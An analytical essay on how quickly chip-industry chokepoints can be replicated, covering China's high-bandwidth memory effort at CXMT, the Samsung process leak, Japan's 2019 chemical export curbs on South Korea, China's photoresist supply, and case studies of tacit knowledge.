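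AI could most easily supply written knowledge, since it can read patents, papers and manuals in bulk. It can also write software, which a scanner needs in large amounts. China already had much of the written knowledge, so AI's help with it might save less time than it seems, although AI could find uses for documents that engineers never had time to study.

AI would help less with components. It could improve the design of a lens or a laser, but a factory still has to make the part and test whether it is accurate enough. It is unclear how much AI could help with tacit know-how, because much of it isn't in any text that a model could learn from. Subsidies are a political decision, and China already has plenty of them.

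If chipmakers collaborate, AI could help engineers learn more from each scanner test. AI Futures Project warns that China's less experienced fabs may be unable to tell whether a fault on a wafer comes from the scanner or from another step. A model with access to data from every tool in the fab might find the cause in hours instead of weeks. Engineers would still have to run enough wafers to produce the data, so a chipmaker would first have to give the scanner time on its production line.

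## High-bandwidth memory and China's effort to make it

Chinese toolmakers have gained the most ground in etching, deposition and cleaning, all of which a factory needs to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). The closest is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones.

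### From memory chips to a finished stack

An HBM stack consists of DRAM chips on top of a base chip. An ordinary DRAM chip exchanges data with the processor over a few dozen wires at most. An HBM stack uses 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4, so it can deliver far more data without especially fast wires.

Data travels up and down the stack through vertical wires. An etching tool cuts thousands of holes into the silicon, each about 5 microns wide and roughly ten times as deep. Other tools line the holes with an insulator and fill them with copper. The wires take up space, which is one reason HBM chips are three or four times the size of ordinary memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

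The factory then fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until the copper ends show. A fresh wafer is about 775 microns thick. The industry standard for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, limits the whole stack to 720 microns, so 12 memory chips and a base chip get about 55 microns each, including the gaps between them. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily.

After testing and cutting, the factory stacks the good chips on the base chip, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Tiny solder bumps connect the copper wires of each chip to those of the next. Samsung and Micron put an adhesive film between the chips and press them together with heat, one layer at a time. SK hynix melts all the solder at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. The film or resin carries heat out of the stack, so a bubble in it can make a chip overheat. A newer method, hybrid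 bonding, joins copper to copper without solder, which makes the stack thinner.

One bad layer can ruin the stack. If layers fail independently,

stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

A process that fails on one layer in 20 therefore wastes almost half of all 12-layer stacks, along with the good chips in them. Even the leading makers struggle with stacking. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, report cracked chips, heat problems and lost yield in 12-layer HBM4. They expect Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra processor to use 12-layer memory, partly because 16-layer stacks are difficult to make.

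Testing the chips before stacking them also keeps defects in the chips themselves from compounding. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 35% of CXMT's chips for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, are good. If CXMT stacked them untested, about one in 4,400 eight-layer stacks would contain only good chips.

### Samsung's wait for Nvidia's approval

Samsung has made DRAM for four decades and can buy any tool it wants, but it still needed about 19 months to get Nvidia, the biggest buyer of HBM, to accept its 12-layer HBM3E. Samsung announced the product in February 2024 and planned to start mass production by the middle of that year. In May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM was failing Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, and that Samsung had been trying to pass them with HBM3 and HBM3E since 2023. Samsung denied that heat and power were the problem.

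In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Samsung had to engineer a new design. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had approved the easier eight-layer version, but for less powerful processors meant for China. Korean newspapers reported that Samsung redesigned the DRAM chip itself to fix the heat problem. The 12-layer version passed in September 2025, according to the same newspapers, a year after SK hynix started mass-producing its own.

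Testing took up only part of those 19 months, because after a failure Samsung had to find a cause, change the chip and make new stacks before Nvidia could test again. TrendForce has estimated that getting from a new wafer to a finished HBM stack takes more than two quarters, which leaves time for about three complete attempts in 19 months. Better diagnosis could have saved Samsung an attempt, but it would not have sped up the wafers' passage through the factory.

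Different customers also set different standards. AMD was using Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E in its AI processors by June 2025, three months before Nvidia reportedly approved it. A Chinese processor designer that cannot legally buy foreign HBM will probably be even less demanding, so CXMT may spend less time on qualification than Samsung did.

### How far CXMT has got

The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. The rule covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of chip area, and it applies to South Korean products because their makers use American technology. According to Wang and colleagues, in practice it stops the three main suppliers from selling China HBM2E, which is a generation older than HBM3, or anything more advanced.

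Some HBM still reaches China. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in third countries who put it into partly assembled modules, which remain legal to ship there. Chinese companies then remove the memory and package it with their own processors. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

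CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025, when analysts put it three to four years behind the leaders (DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). It planned mass production for 2026, but Mujtaba reported a delay to the second half of the year (*China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). In June 2026, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 consistently, and they thought it might skip that generation.

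CXMT seems to have progressed quickly. By August it was making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

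Although CXMT's samples carry the HBM3E label, one of Reuters' sources said they performed more like SK hynix's HBM3. SK hynix started mass production of HBM3 in mid-2022 and of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is a little under three years behind SK hynix by product name and more than four by performance. Samsung is already selling HBM4 and has sent customers samples of the next version.

CXMT's yield is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to Reuters' sources. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' estimate for eight-layer HBM3, in which 35% of chips and 70% of stacks are good, so about 25% of the output is usable. A stack yield of 70% implies a success rate of 95.6% per layer if all the losses come from stacking. At that rate, 59% of 12-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would drop to about 21%.

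Such yields are poor but not unusual for a struggling maker. In March 2024, Reuters cited analysts who put Samsung's HBM3 yield at 10% to 20%, although Samsung disputed this. Samsung recovered, but it had far more experience than CXMT, which may not recover as fast.

Low yields limit how many AI processors China can make. If a wafer holds 500 HBM chips and 175 of them work, that is enough for about 22 eight-layer stacks, of which 15 survive assembly. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be able to process about 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. At 15 stacks per wafer, an average of 40,000 wafers a month during 2027 would produce about 7 million stacks, enough for 0.9 million processors with eight stacks each or 1.8 million with four. In Rhodium Group's more optimistic scenarios, Huawei and SMIC make enough dies for several million processors, so they would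 run short of memory first. A yield of 70% would almost triple the number of stacks from the same wafers.

CXMT also has a commercial reason not to hurry into HBM. Ordinary DRAM is scarce and expensive in 2026, and a CXMT wafer used for it yields more than three times as many bits as one used for HBM. The company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. But the government's new five-year plan for electronics manufacturing names HBM as a research priority for the first time, as DIGITIMES's *China elevates HBM and HBF in five-year plan* (2026) reports. Wang and colleagues expect official pressure to raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

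### Partners, tools and Huawei's own memory

CXMT works with Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packaging company. YMTC, the flash memory maker, is expected to concentrate on assembling HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC's subsidiary XMC started an HBM project around 2024 and bought enough hybrid bonding equipment to process about 3,000 wafers a month.

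Huawei already ships processors with its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes the memory. It will present a paper in February 2027 on a custom design with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4 (Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026)). More lines can make up for slower ones, and Wang and colleagues think custom designs will let Huawei and CXMT close the gap in bandwidth.

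But Huawei's paper describes bonding five whole wafers together before cutting them up, so the factory can't discard bad chips before stacking. If 85% of the chips on each wafer worked, only 44% of the stacks would have five good layers, even with perfect bonding. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM3 chips, about one stack in 200 would. Spare circuits can make some of the other stacks usable, but the design needs much higher yields than CXMT seems to get.

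The DRAM wafers are also where China depends most on foreign tools. CXMT needs immersion DUV scanners to print them, and China has barely begun to make its own. CXMT doesn't need EUV yet. Micron prints the DRAM for both HBM3E and HBM4 without EUV, and Wang and colleagues think CXMT's next DRAM process can also do without it, though with more difficulty. China is also weak in inspection tools, which makes it harder to find out why chips fail.

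Stacking is less exposed to export controls, although foreign companies such as Japan's Disco, which makes wafer grinders, lead in much of the equipment. Chinese toolmakers including Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are developing their own assembly tools. Wang and colleagues still consider stacking the main obstacle to CXMT's HBM, because the company lacks experience with it.

### What Samsung's leaked recipes were worth

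CXMT started in 2016 without a DRAM design or a process for making one. It built partly on the work of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents, and its leaders once said they had 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT also used stolen Samsung technology.

In December 2025 the prosecutors charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive. They said a researcher leaving for CXMT had copied manufacturing steps by hand, and that CXMT used the notes to reconstruct the process, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. The notes covered more than 600 steps and included gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*.

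One defendant, a former Samsung engineer named Jeon, received a seven-year sentence in April 2026. In August, Jeon testified that CXMT lacked basic laboratories, had no plans to do its own research and wanted Samsung's recipe from the beginning (TechSpot, *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*). A former Samsung manager appealing a long sentence has since admitted that CXMT used Samsung's process (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). Defendants may make admissions in the hope of a shorter sentence, but the two accounts agree.

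The recipe cost far less to buy than to develop. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) developing the process. Jeon supplied the data for about $2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*.

The leak saved CXMT less time than those figures suggest. 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, dates it to 2016. CXMT began mass production of comparable memory in 2023 or 2024, depending on the account, so it took seven or eight years even with the recipe, longer than Samsung had taken to develop the process. But CXMT had to build a factory and train a workforce in that time, which Samsung did not. The leaked settings suited Samsung's machines and materials, so CXMT had to adjust and test them on its own.

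Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT reached mass production two years earlier than expected. If the leak accounts for all of that, it cut a nine- or ten-year effort by about a fifth. This estimate is very rough because it depends on how accurate the original forecast was, and CXMT also had Qimonda's documents and many experienced recruits.

The recruits make it hard to tell how much the written steps helped on their own. Wang and colleagues argue that people mattered more than documents in the long run. Their best example is Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a former Qimonda vice president who could tell CXMT's engineers which old design choices to keep. Prosecutors say the stolen recipes also helped prepare the way for Chinese HBM. That is plausible for the DRAM chips in HBM, but the reported notes covered DRAM manufacturing rather than stacking, where CXMT is still struggling.

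### Why HBM is easier to replicate than EUV

The three main HBM makers fill their stacks in at least two different ways, so a follower doesn't have to reproduce one firm's exact solution. China can also build on its existing DRAM business. CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and processes hundreds of thousands of wafers a month, which gives its engineers many chances to find and fix faults. A Chinese EUV team has fewer such chances because no fab uses its prototype.

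Imperfect HBM is also much more useful than an imperfect EUV scanner. A scanner whose mirrors blur the pattern can't print usable chips. A processor with HBM3 is slower than one with HBM4 but can still train AI models, and China can use more processors to make up some of the difference.

CXMT began developing HBM3E internally as early as 2024, so if it reaches mass production in 2027, the effort will have taken about three years. That is fast, but CXMT had already spent eight years building a DRAM business with state money. By 2027 the leading manufacturers will probably have moved on to the successor of HBM4, so CXMT could supply much of China's demand and still be as far behind as it is now.

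The United States is in a much easier position because Micron, an American company, already makes HBM in quantity. But Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so if the United States lost access to Asian factories, it would have to build and equip new ones at home. It would already have the manufacturing process and many of the people who know how to run it.

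## Specialty chemicals: Japan's 2019 export curbs and South Korea's response

South Korea makes most of the world's HBM but relies on Japan for some of the chemicals in it, such as underfill, the resin that fills the gaps between stacked chips. 이 (2026), in *[ET톡]한국산 HBM, 그사이 '한 줄'은 일본산*, writes that Japanese companies still supply most of the underfill used in mass production, although Korean firms already offer samples.

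In July 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three other chemicals used to make chips. South Korea's response is the closest thing to an experiment on how fast a rich country with a strong chip industry can replace such products.

### Why knowing the ingredients is not enough

Hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers, is a simple molecule of one hydrogen atom and one fluorine atom. Manufacturers make it by reacting the mineral fluorspar with sulfuric acid, and the crude product contains traces of arsenic, phosphorus and silicon. Tiny amounts of such impurities can get into the wafer and stop a transistor from working, so the purest grades contain at most a few parts per trillion of most metals. At one part per trillion of iron by weight, a gram of acid still contains about 10 billion iron atoms.

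Most of the skill in making etching-grade hydrogen fluoride is in purifying it. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, found that Japan made less than 5% of the world's hydrogen fluoride, while Japanese media put its share of the etching grade at 70%. Japanese firms bought crude material from China and purified it. A supplier also has to keep its own tanks, pipes and drums from contaminating the purified acid.

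Photoresist is much more complicated. The kinds that print fine features combine a polymer, a compound that releases acid when light hits it, a solvent and small amounts of additives. In the most common type, the acid makes the exposed polymer soluble, and a developer then washes it away. A chemist with a sample can identify the main ingredients, but would find it harder to determine how much the polymer chains vary in length, which trace additives are present and how the maker combined everything. Suppliers keep these details secret.

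The maker also has to balance how fine a pattern the resist can print, how little light it needs, and how smooth the line edges are. Improving one usually makes another worse, as Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026) explains. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 EUV photons hit a square of 10 by 10 nanometres. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed typically varies by about 5% from one square to the next, which makes the lines rough. A resist that needed half the dose would speed up the scanner, but the variation would grow to 7%. The maker could instead let the acid spread further, so that each photon changes more of the polymer, but that blurs the pattern.

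Goodman and colleagues report that each EUV resist formula is specific to one customer, one use and one manufacturing process. Fabs typically buy resist in batches of 10 to 100 kilograms, and every batch has to perform the same. If a batch needs slightly more light than the one before, the printed lines come out at a different width.

Qualification therefore takes several rounds. The chipmaker describes what it needs, and the supplier sends samples. Over weeks or months, the chipmaker tests them and asks for changes to the best ones. Proving that the supplier can make the chosen version in quantity and with consistent quality can take several more months. A chipmaker that switches suppliers has to start again, even if the new resist has nominally the same formula. It cannot easily stockpile enough to cover the wait, because resist keeps for only three to six months.

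### What Japan restricted

Japan announced the restrictions on 1 July 2019. They covered hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic for flexible displays. Japanese companies needed a separate licence for each export contract, and people in the industry thought a licence might take three months or more. Japan said it had found problems with how South Korea handled sensitive goods. News media mostly described the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

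South Korea had far more to lose than Japan if shipments stopped. Each month, it imported about $34 million of the listed chemicals from Japan and exported about $8.4 billion of chips and display parts that depended on them, or roughly 250 times as much.

But the restrictions affected the three chemicals differently. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of these chemicals to South Korea with its exports to other countries and with its exports of similar products. They estimated that the restrictions cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8% in the first three months, but found no clear fall in photoresist or polyimide exports.

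The main reason is that the rules covered only some kinds of photoresist and polyimide. The restricted photoresists, mainly those for EUV, made up less than 1% of their trade category by weight. But EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while the photoresist South Korea imported from Japan in 2018 cost $150 on average, so 1% of the weight would be about a quarter of the value. Japan also began approving some photoresist exports in August 2019 and allowed three-year licences for some buyers that December.

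Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023. The table compares Japan's share of South Korean imports in 2018 with its share in 2022, the last full year before that.

| Chemical | Japan's share, 2018 | Japan's share, 2022 | Fall in share | Korean mass production of an advanced grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 41.9% | 7.7% | 82% | early 2020 (liquid), mid-2020 (gas) |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.7% | 33.3% | 26% | soon after the curbs |
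| Photoresist | 93.2% | 77.4% | 17% | end of 2022 |

The 2022 shares come from The Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. The same newspaper's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* reports falls since 2018 of 11.4 percentage points for hydrogen fluoride and 34.2 for polyimide, but it seems to have swapped the two figures. *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again* puts hydrogen fluoride's 2018 share at 41.9%, exactly 34.2 points above its 2022 share. The table's 2018 figure for polyimide assumes the two falls were swapped.

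The polyimide row is the least reliable, because the share depends on which products the statistics include. South Korea's trade association put Japan's share at 93.7% in early 2019. In broader trade categories, Japan supplied 22% of the powder and 85% of the film. Kolon Industries and other Korean firms started making polyimide quickly, but by 2023 they still could not fully replace the Japanese material. Polyimide is a poor test of replication speed because Japan restricted only some grades and exports never clearly fell.

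### Hydrogen fluoride: mostly real replacement

South Korea's monthly imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from an average of $5.6 million in 2018 to under $1 million in July 2019 and almost nothing in August. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, was already building a new plant, and the government sped up the paperwork, according to the Taipei Times (2019). On 2 January 2020, six months after the curbs began, the industry ministry announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce the high-purity liquid form. SK Materials followed with the gas in mid-2020. By September 2020, Samsung had said it was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

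Japan did not let Morita Chemical, one of the two main Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, resume exports to South Korea until late December 2019, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* By then Soulbrain's product was almost ready.

Trade figures suggest that production in South Korea filled most of the gap. Imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $8.3 million in 2022. Total imports fell from $159.5 million to about $108 million, so imports from other countries rose by only about $7 million. Prices may have changed, but South Korean chipmakers are unlikely to have needed less of the chemical after four years of growth.

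Li Panpan, of the Chinese news site ijiwei, notes that China's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose from 52% in 2018 to 78% in early 2022. The share rose mainly because imports from Japan had almost disappeared. Imports from China were worth about the same in both years, $83 million in 2018 and $84 million in 2022, so the higher share doesn't mean that South Korea exchanged dependence on Japan for dependence on China. South Korea does still depend on China for fluorspar, as Japan does.

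Some of the new production in South Korea also belongs to Japanese companies. Makioka and Zhang looked at four Korean chemical makers and at the South Korean subsidiaries of four Japanese ones. The Korean companies' average sales were 39% higher in 2019 to 2021 than in the previous three years, and the Japanese subsidiaries' were 56% higher. The samples are small and cover more than hydrogen fluoride, but they suggest that Japanese firms kept part of the market by moving closer to their customers.

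In 2022 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei called South Korea's efforts stagnant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan had fallen by 86% between 2018 and 2020, then risen by 34% in 2021. But that rise was from a very low base, to about $12.5 million, and imports fell by a third in 2022.

### Photoresist: partly Japanese supply by another route

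Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell slowly, from 92.9% in the year before the curbs to 86.8% in the year after and 84.9% in the 11 months after that, according to Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*.

Imports from Belgium explain part of that fall. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the curbs raised the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium more than tenfold in the first three months. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram rather than a larger quantity, which suggests that buyers had switched to EUV resist. Samsung was buying it from a joint venture between JSR, a leading Japanese photoresist maker, and the Belgian research centre imec. These purchases appear in trade statistics as a move away from Japan, although the technology was still largely Japanese.

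The rerouting may also explain why two figures for Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist in 2024 differ so much. SemiMedia (2025) gives 65.4%, while DIGITIMES gives about 95%. The first may be a share by value and the second a share by weight. The 5% from other countries would then have to cost about ten times as much per kilogram as the resist from Japan, which is plausible if much of it is EUV resist from Belgium. In that case, South Korea has reduced its dependence on Japanese companies by much less than the 65.4% figure suggests.

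Future import figures will be even harder to interpret. In November 2024 JSR broke ground on a plant in South Korea, with the Korean government's support. Once the plant is running, imports from Japan could fall even if no Korean company has learned to make the product.

Korean producers have made some progress of their own. In 2019, Samsung was already buying photoresist for its less fine patterns from Dongjin Semichem. At the end of 2022, three and a half years after the curbs, Dongjin mass-produced a grade that South Korea had not made before. But Digital Today reports that Dongjin's work on EUV resist is still aimed at ordinary EUV machines. For the newer High-NA machines, the industry thinks good yields are difficult without Japanese materials.

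South Korea's response had both money and official attention. In August 2019 the government put 100 products on a strategic list and promised 7.8 trillion won (over $6 billion) over seven years. A year later it extended the list to 338 products. But in October 2026 Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reported that the programme still had no indicators for checking its goals and results. When the curbs ended, Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, said that South Korea had not fully replaced the three materials with domestic production and had instead bought some of them through other countries, at prices perhaps 10 to 20% higher.

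That extra cost was small compared with what a halt in chip production would have cost. The Korea Times (2020) quotes a trade association analyst who said new suppliers and local production had prevented setbacks. South Korea's chip exports fell in late 2019, but world demand for memory was weak at the time, so Makioka and Zhang don't treat the fall as clear evidence of harm.

### China's photoresist supply

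China's chipmakers buy more than a quarter of the world's photoresist and get most of the advanced kinds from Japan. The industry names photoresists after the light they respond to. The oldest types, g-line and i-line, respond to light from mercury lamps. KrF resist works with 248-nanometre lasers and ArF resist with 193-nanometre lasers. SMIC uses ArF resist for its 7-nanometre chips. The table compares estimates of China's domestic supply from Huxiu and from a commentary on the Taiwanese site Yam News, *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026).

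| Type | Chinese-made share (Huxiu) | Chinese-made share (Yam News) |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | over 30% | over 60% |
| KrF | over 15% in 2025 | under 5% |
| ArF | several firms supply it in batches | – |
| EUV | still in development | – |

Huxiu and TrendForce both report that China makes a much larger share of older photoresist types than of KrF, but their figures differ. Huxiu puts the overall share at about 15% in 2024, up from 5% five years earlier, while TrendForce cites about 10% and a target of 40% for 2026.

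That target looks out of reach for advanced photoresists. Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to develop an ArF resist, sold just over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) of it in 2024, according to China Daily. That was about 0.2% of China's $771 million photoresist market that year. Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese supplier, hopes to mass-produce several core materials for advanced photoresists by about 2031 (TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026)).

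Rumours spread in late 2025 and again in mid-2026 that Japan had stopped selling China photoresist. Japan's chief cabinet secretary denied it in December 2025. Huxiu also points to Chinese customs data, which show steady imports from Japan of more than 8,900 tonnes in the first five months of 2026. That total is 13 times the weight of photoresist that South Korea imported from Japan in all of 2023, so the Chinese category must include a lot of cheaper chemicals, and a halt in ArF sales might not show up in the data.

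Yam News relays a Chinese blogger's claim that Japan has lengthened its export reviews to 90 days and that new orders for ArF resist have almost stopped. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and there are no reports of Chinese fabs stopping production for lack of resist. But even a short interruption could hurt production. In 2021 a pause in deliveries from Shin-Etsu, a Japanese supplier, reportedly cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20%.

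EUV resist is less urgent for China, which has no EUV scanner in production. But this also leaves Chinese chemists without a fab in which to test their formulas. They can do early experiments with other EUV light sources, but they cannot tune a resist to a production process until one exists. If China gets a production scanner in the 2030s, much of the work of qualifying a domestic resist will start only then.

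### What decided the speed

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a simple chemical that must be very pure, much faster than Japanese photoresist, which is more complex. A Korean company could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride within about six months, while a comparable step in advanced photoresist took three and a half years. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell by four fifths. Its share of photoresist imports fell by about a sixth, partly because shipments were rerouted.

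Complexity doesn't explain all of the difference. Japan cut off hydrogen fluoride almost completely, so South Korean chipmakers had to accept a substitute, but they could still buy nearly all the photoresist they wanted. Before the curbs, South Korea also got more than half of its hydrogen fluoride from countries other than Japan, and Soulbrain's plant was already under construction. If Japan had cut off photoresist completely, Dongjin might have got its resist into production sooner, because Samsung would have had more reason to help.

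China's domestic share is lowest for the most demanding resists, which supports the idea that complexity matters. Part of the pattern, though, is probably that Chinese firms have had longer to work on the older types. China's trade policy is also consistent with the idea that complexity matters. In September 2026 China began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a simple gas that fabs use to deposit silicon films (Naharnet's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026)). It has put no such barrier on advanced photoresist, which it could not easily replace.

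AI may help chemists find a good formula in fewer attempts, but even a finished product, like the Korean underfill, has to pass qualification.

The United States would also struggle to replace Japanese EUV resist if it lost access to it. DuPont had stopped developing its own by 2019, and Goodman and colleagues estimated that firms in its position would need several years to resume development and begin production. They named Inpria, an Oregon start-up with a tin-oxide resist, as the American alternative, but the Japanese company JSR bought it in 2021.

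## Know-how that is not written down

In several of the cases so far, the recipe alone was not enough. CXMT had Samsung's process steps and still took seven or eight years to mass-produce comparable memory, and the Shenzhen team probably could not have built its EUV prototype without former ASML engineers. But both also had to find parts and train people, so we can't tell from these cases how much the missing know-how delayed them. Sociologists and government auditors have studied a few other cases closely enough to identify exactly what was missing.

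Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Whether the knowledge can be put into words matters a lot for AI. A patient interviewer could get engineers to explain things they have never written down, but an AI system would have to find another way to learn things nobody can explain.

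### Seven laboratories and a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in January 1970. The laser worked at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians prevented this by sending the current across the tube in pulses too short for an arc to form.

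The TEA laser was cheap and fairly simple. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the basic version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. Collins later visited the North American laboratories that had helped the British ones.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had one, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped 12 such links, four of which involved someone moving for a longer stay. Respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

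In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the visitors picked up. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, on the bench. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold it close to the top electrode. The diagram doesn't show how long the connecting wire should be, but a long wire resists a sudden change in current:

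voltage needed = inductance × change in current / time

A metre of straight wire has an inductance of about one millionth of a henry. If the current has to rise by 1,000 amps in a tenth of a microsecond, that metre of wire alone uses up 10,000 volts.

A visit did not guarantee success, because the hosts often didn't know which details mattered. One researcher had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Hosts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the tolerances were tight, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates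 that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 in this case.

Competitors were holding back some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Several scientists said they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article was far more helpful, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Even so, an American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

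In an important exception, a British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians. Collins cites them as a sign that a laboratory could reinvent it. The two laboratories seem never to have thought of the simpler version. Skilled people with the right equipment could apparently make up for the missing know-how by experimenting.

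They could do so quickly because each experiment was quick. The delay from missing know-how is roughly

delay = extra attempts × time per attempt

If a missing detail leads to ten extra attempts, one after another, and each takes three weeks, the delay is about seven months. An HBM maker waits more than two quarters for a finished stack, so ten extra attempts would take it at least five years.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating. Western scientists managed to repeat them only in the summer of 1999, after about 20 years, the longest delay Collins has studied. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. A government racing to replace a chokepoint technology would presumably try harder than a few physics laboratories did.

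### What bomb designers could not put into words

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the technology. They base this on the history of weapons programmes and on what designers told them.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, describes two attempts to copy the first American atomic bomb design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists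 had worked on the original, and it ended up with a significantly different design.

Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do so after being devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the Soviet difficulty but argue that both countries also had to create the engineering skills afresh. The Americans had underestimated how much of this work there would be. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the new weapons laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

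The designers' views on computers are more directly relevant to AI. By the mid-1990s the American laboratories were running simulation programs of up to a million lines on the world's most powerful supercomputers. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that human judgement was still needed. They may have been right, but experts in any field are likely to think their own judgement is irreplaceable.

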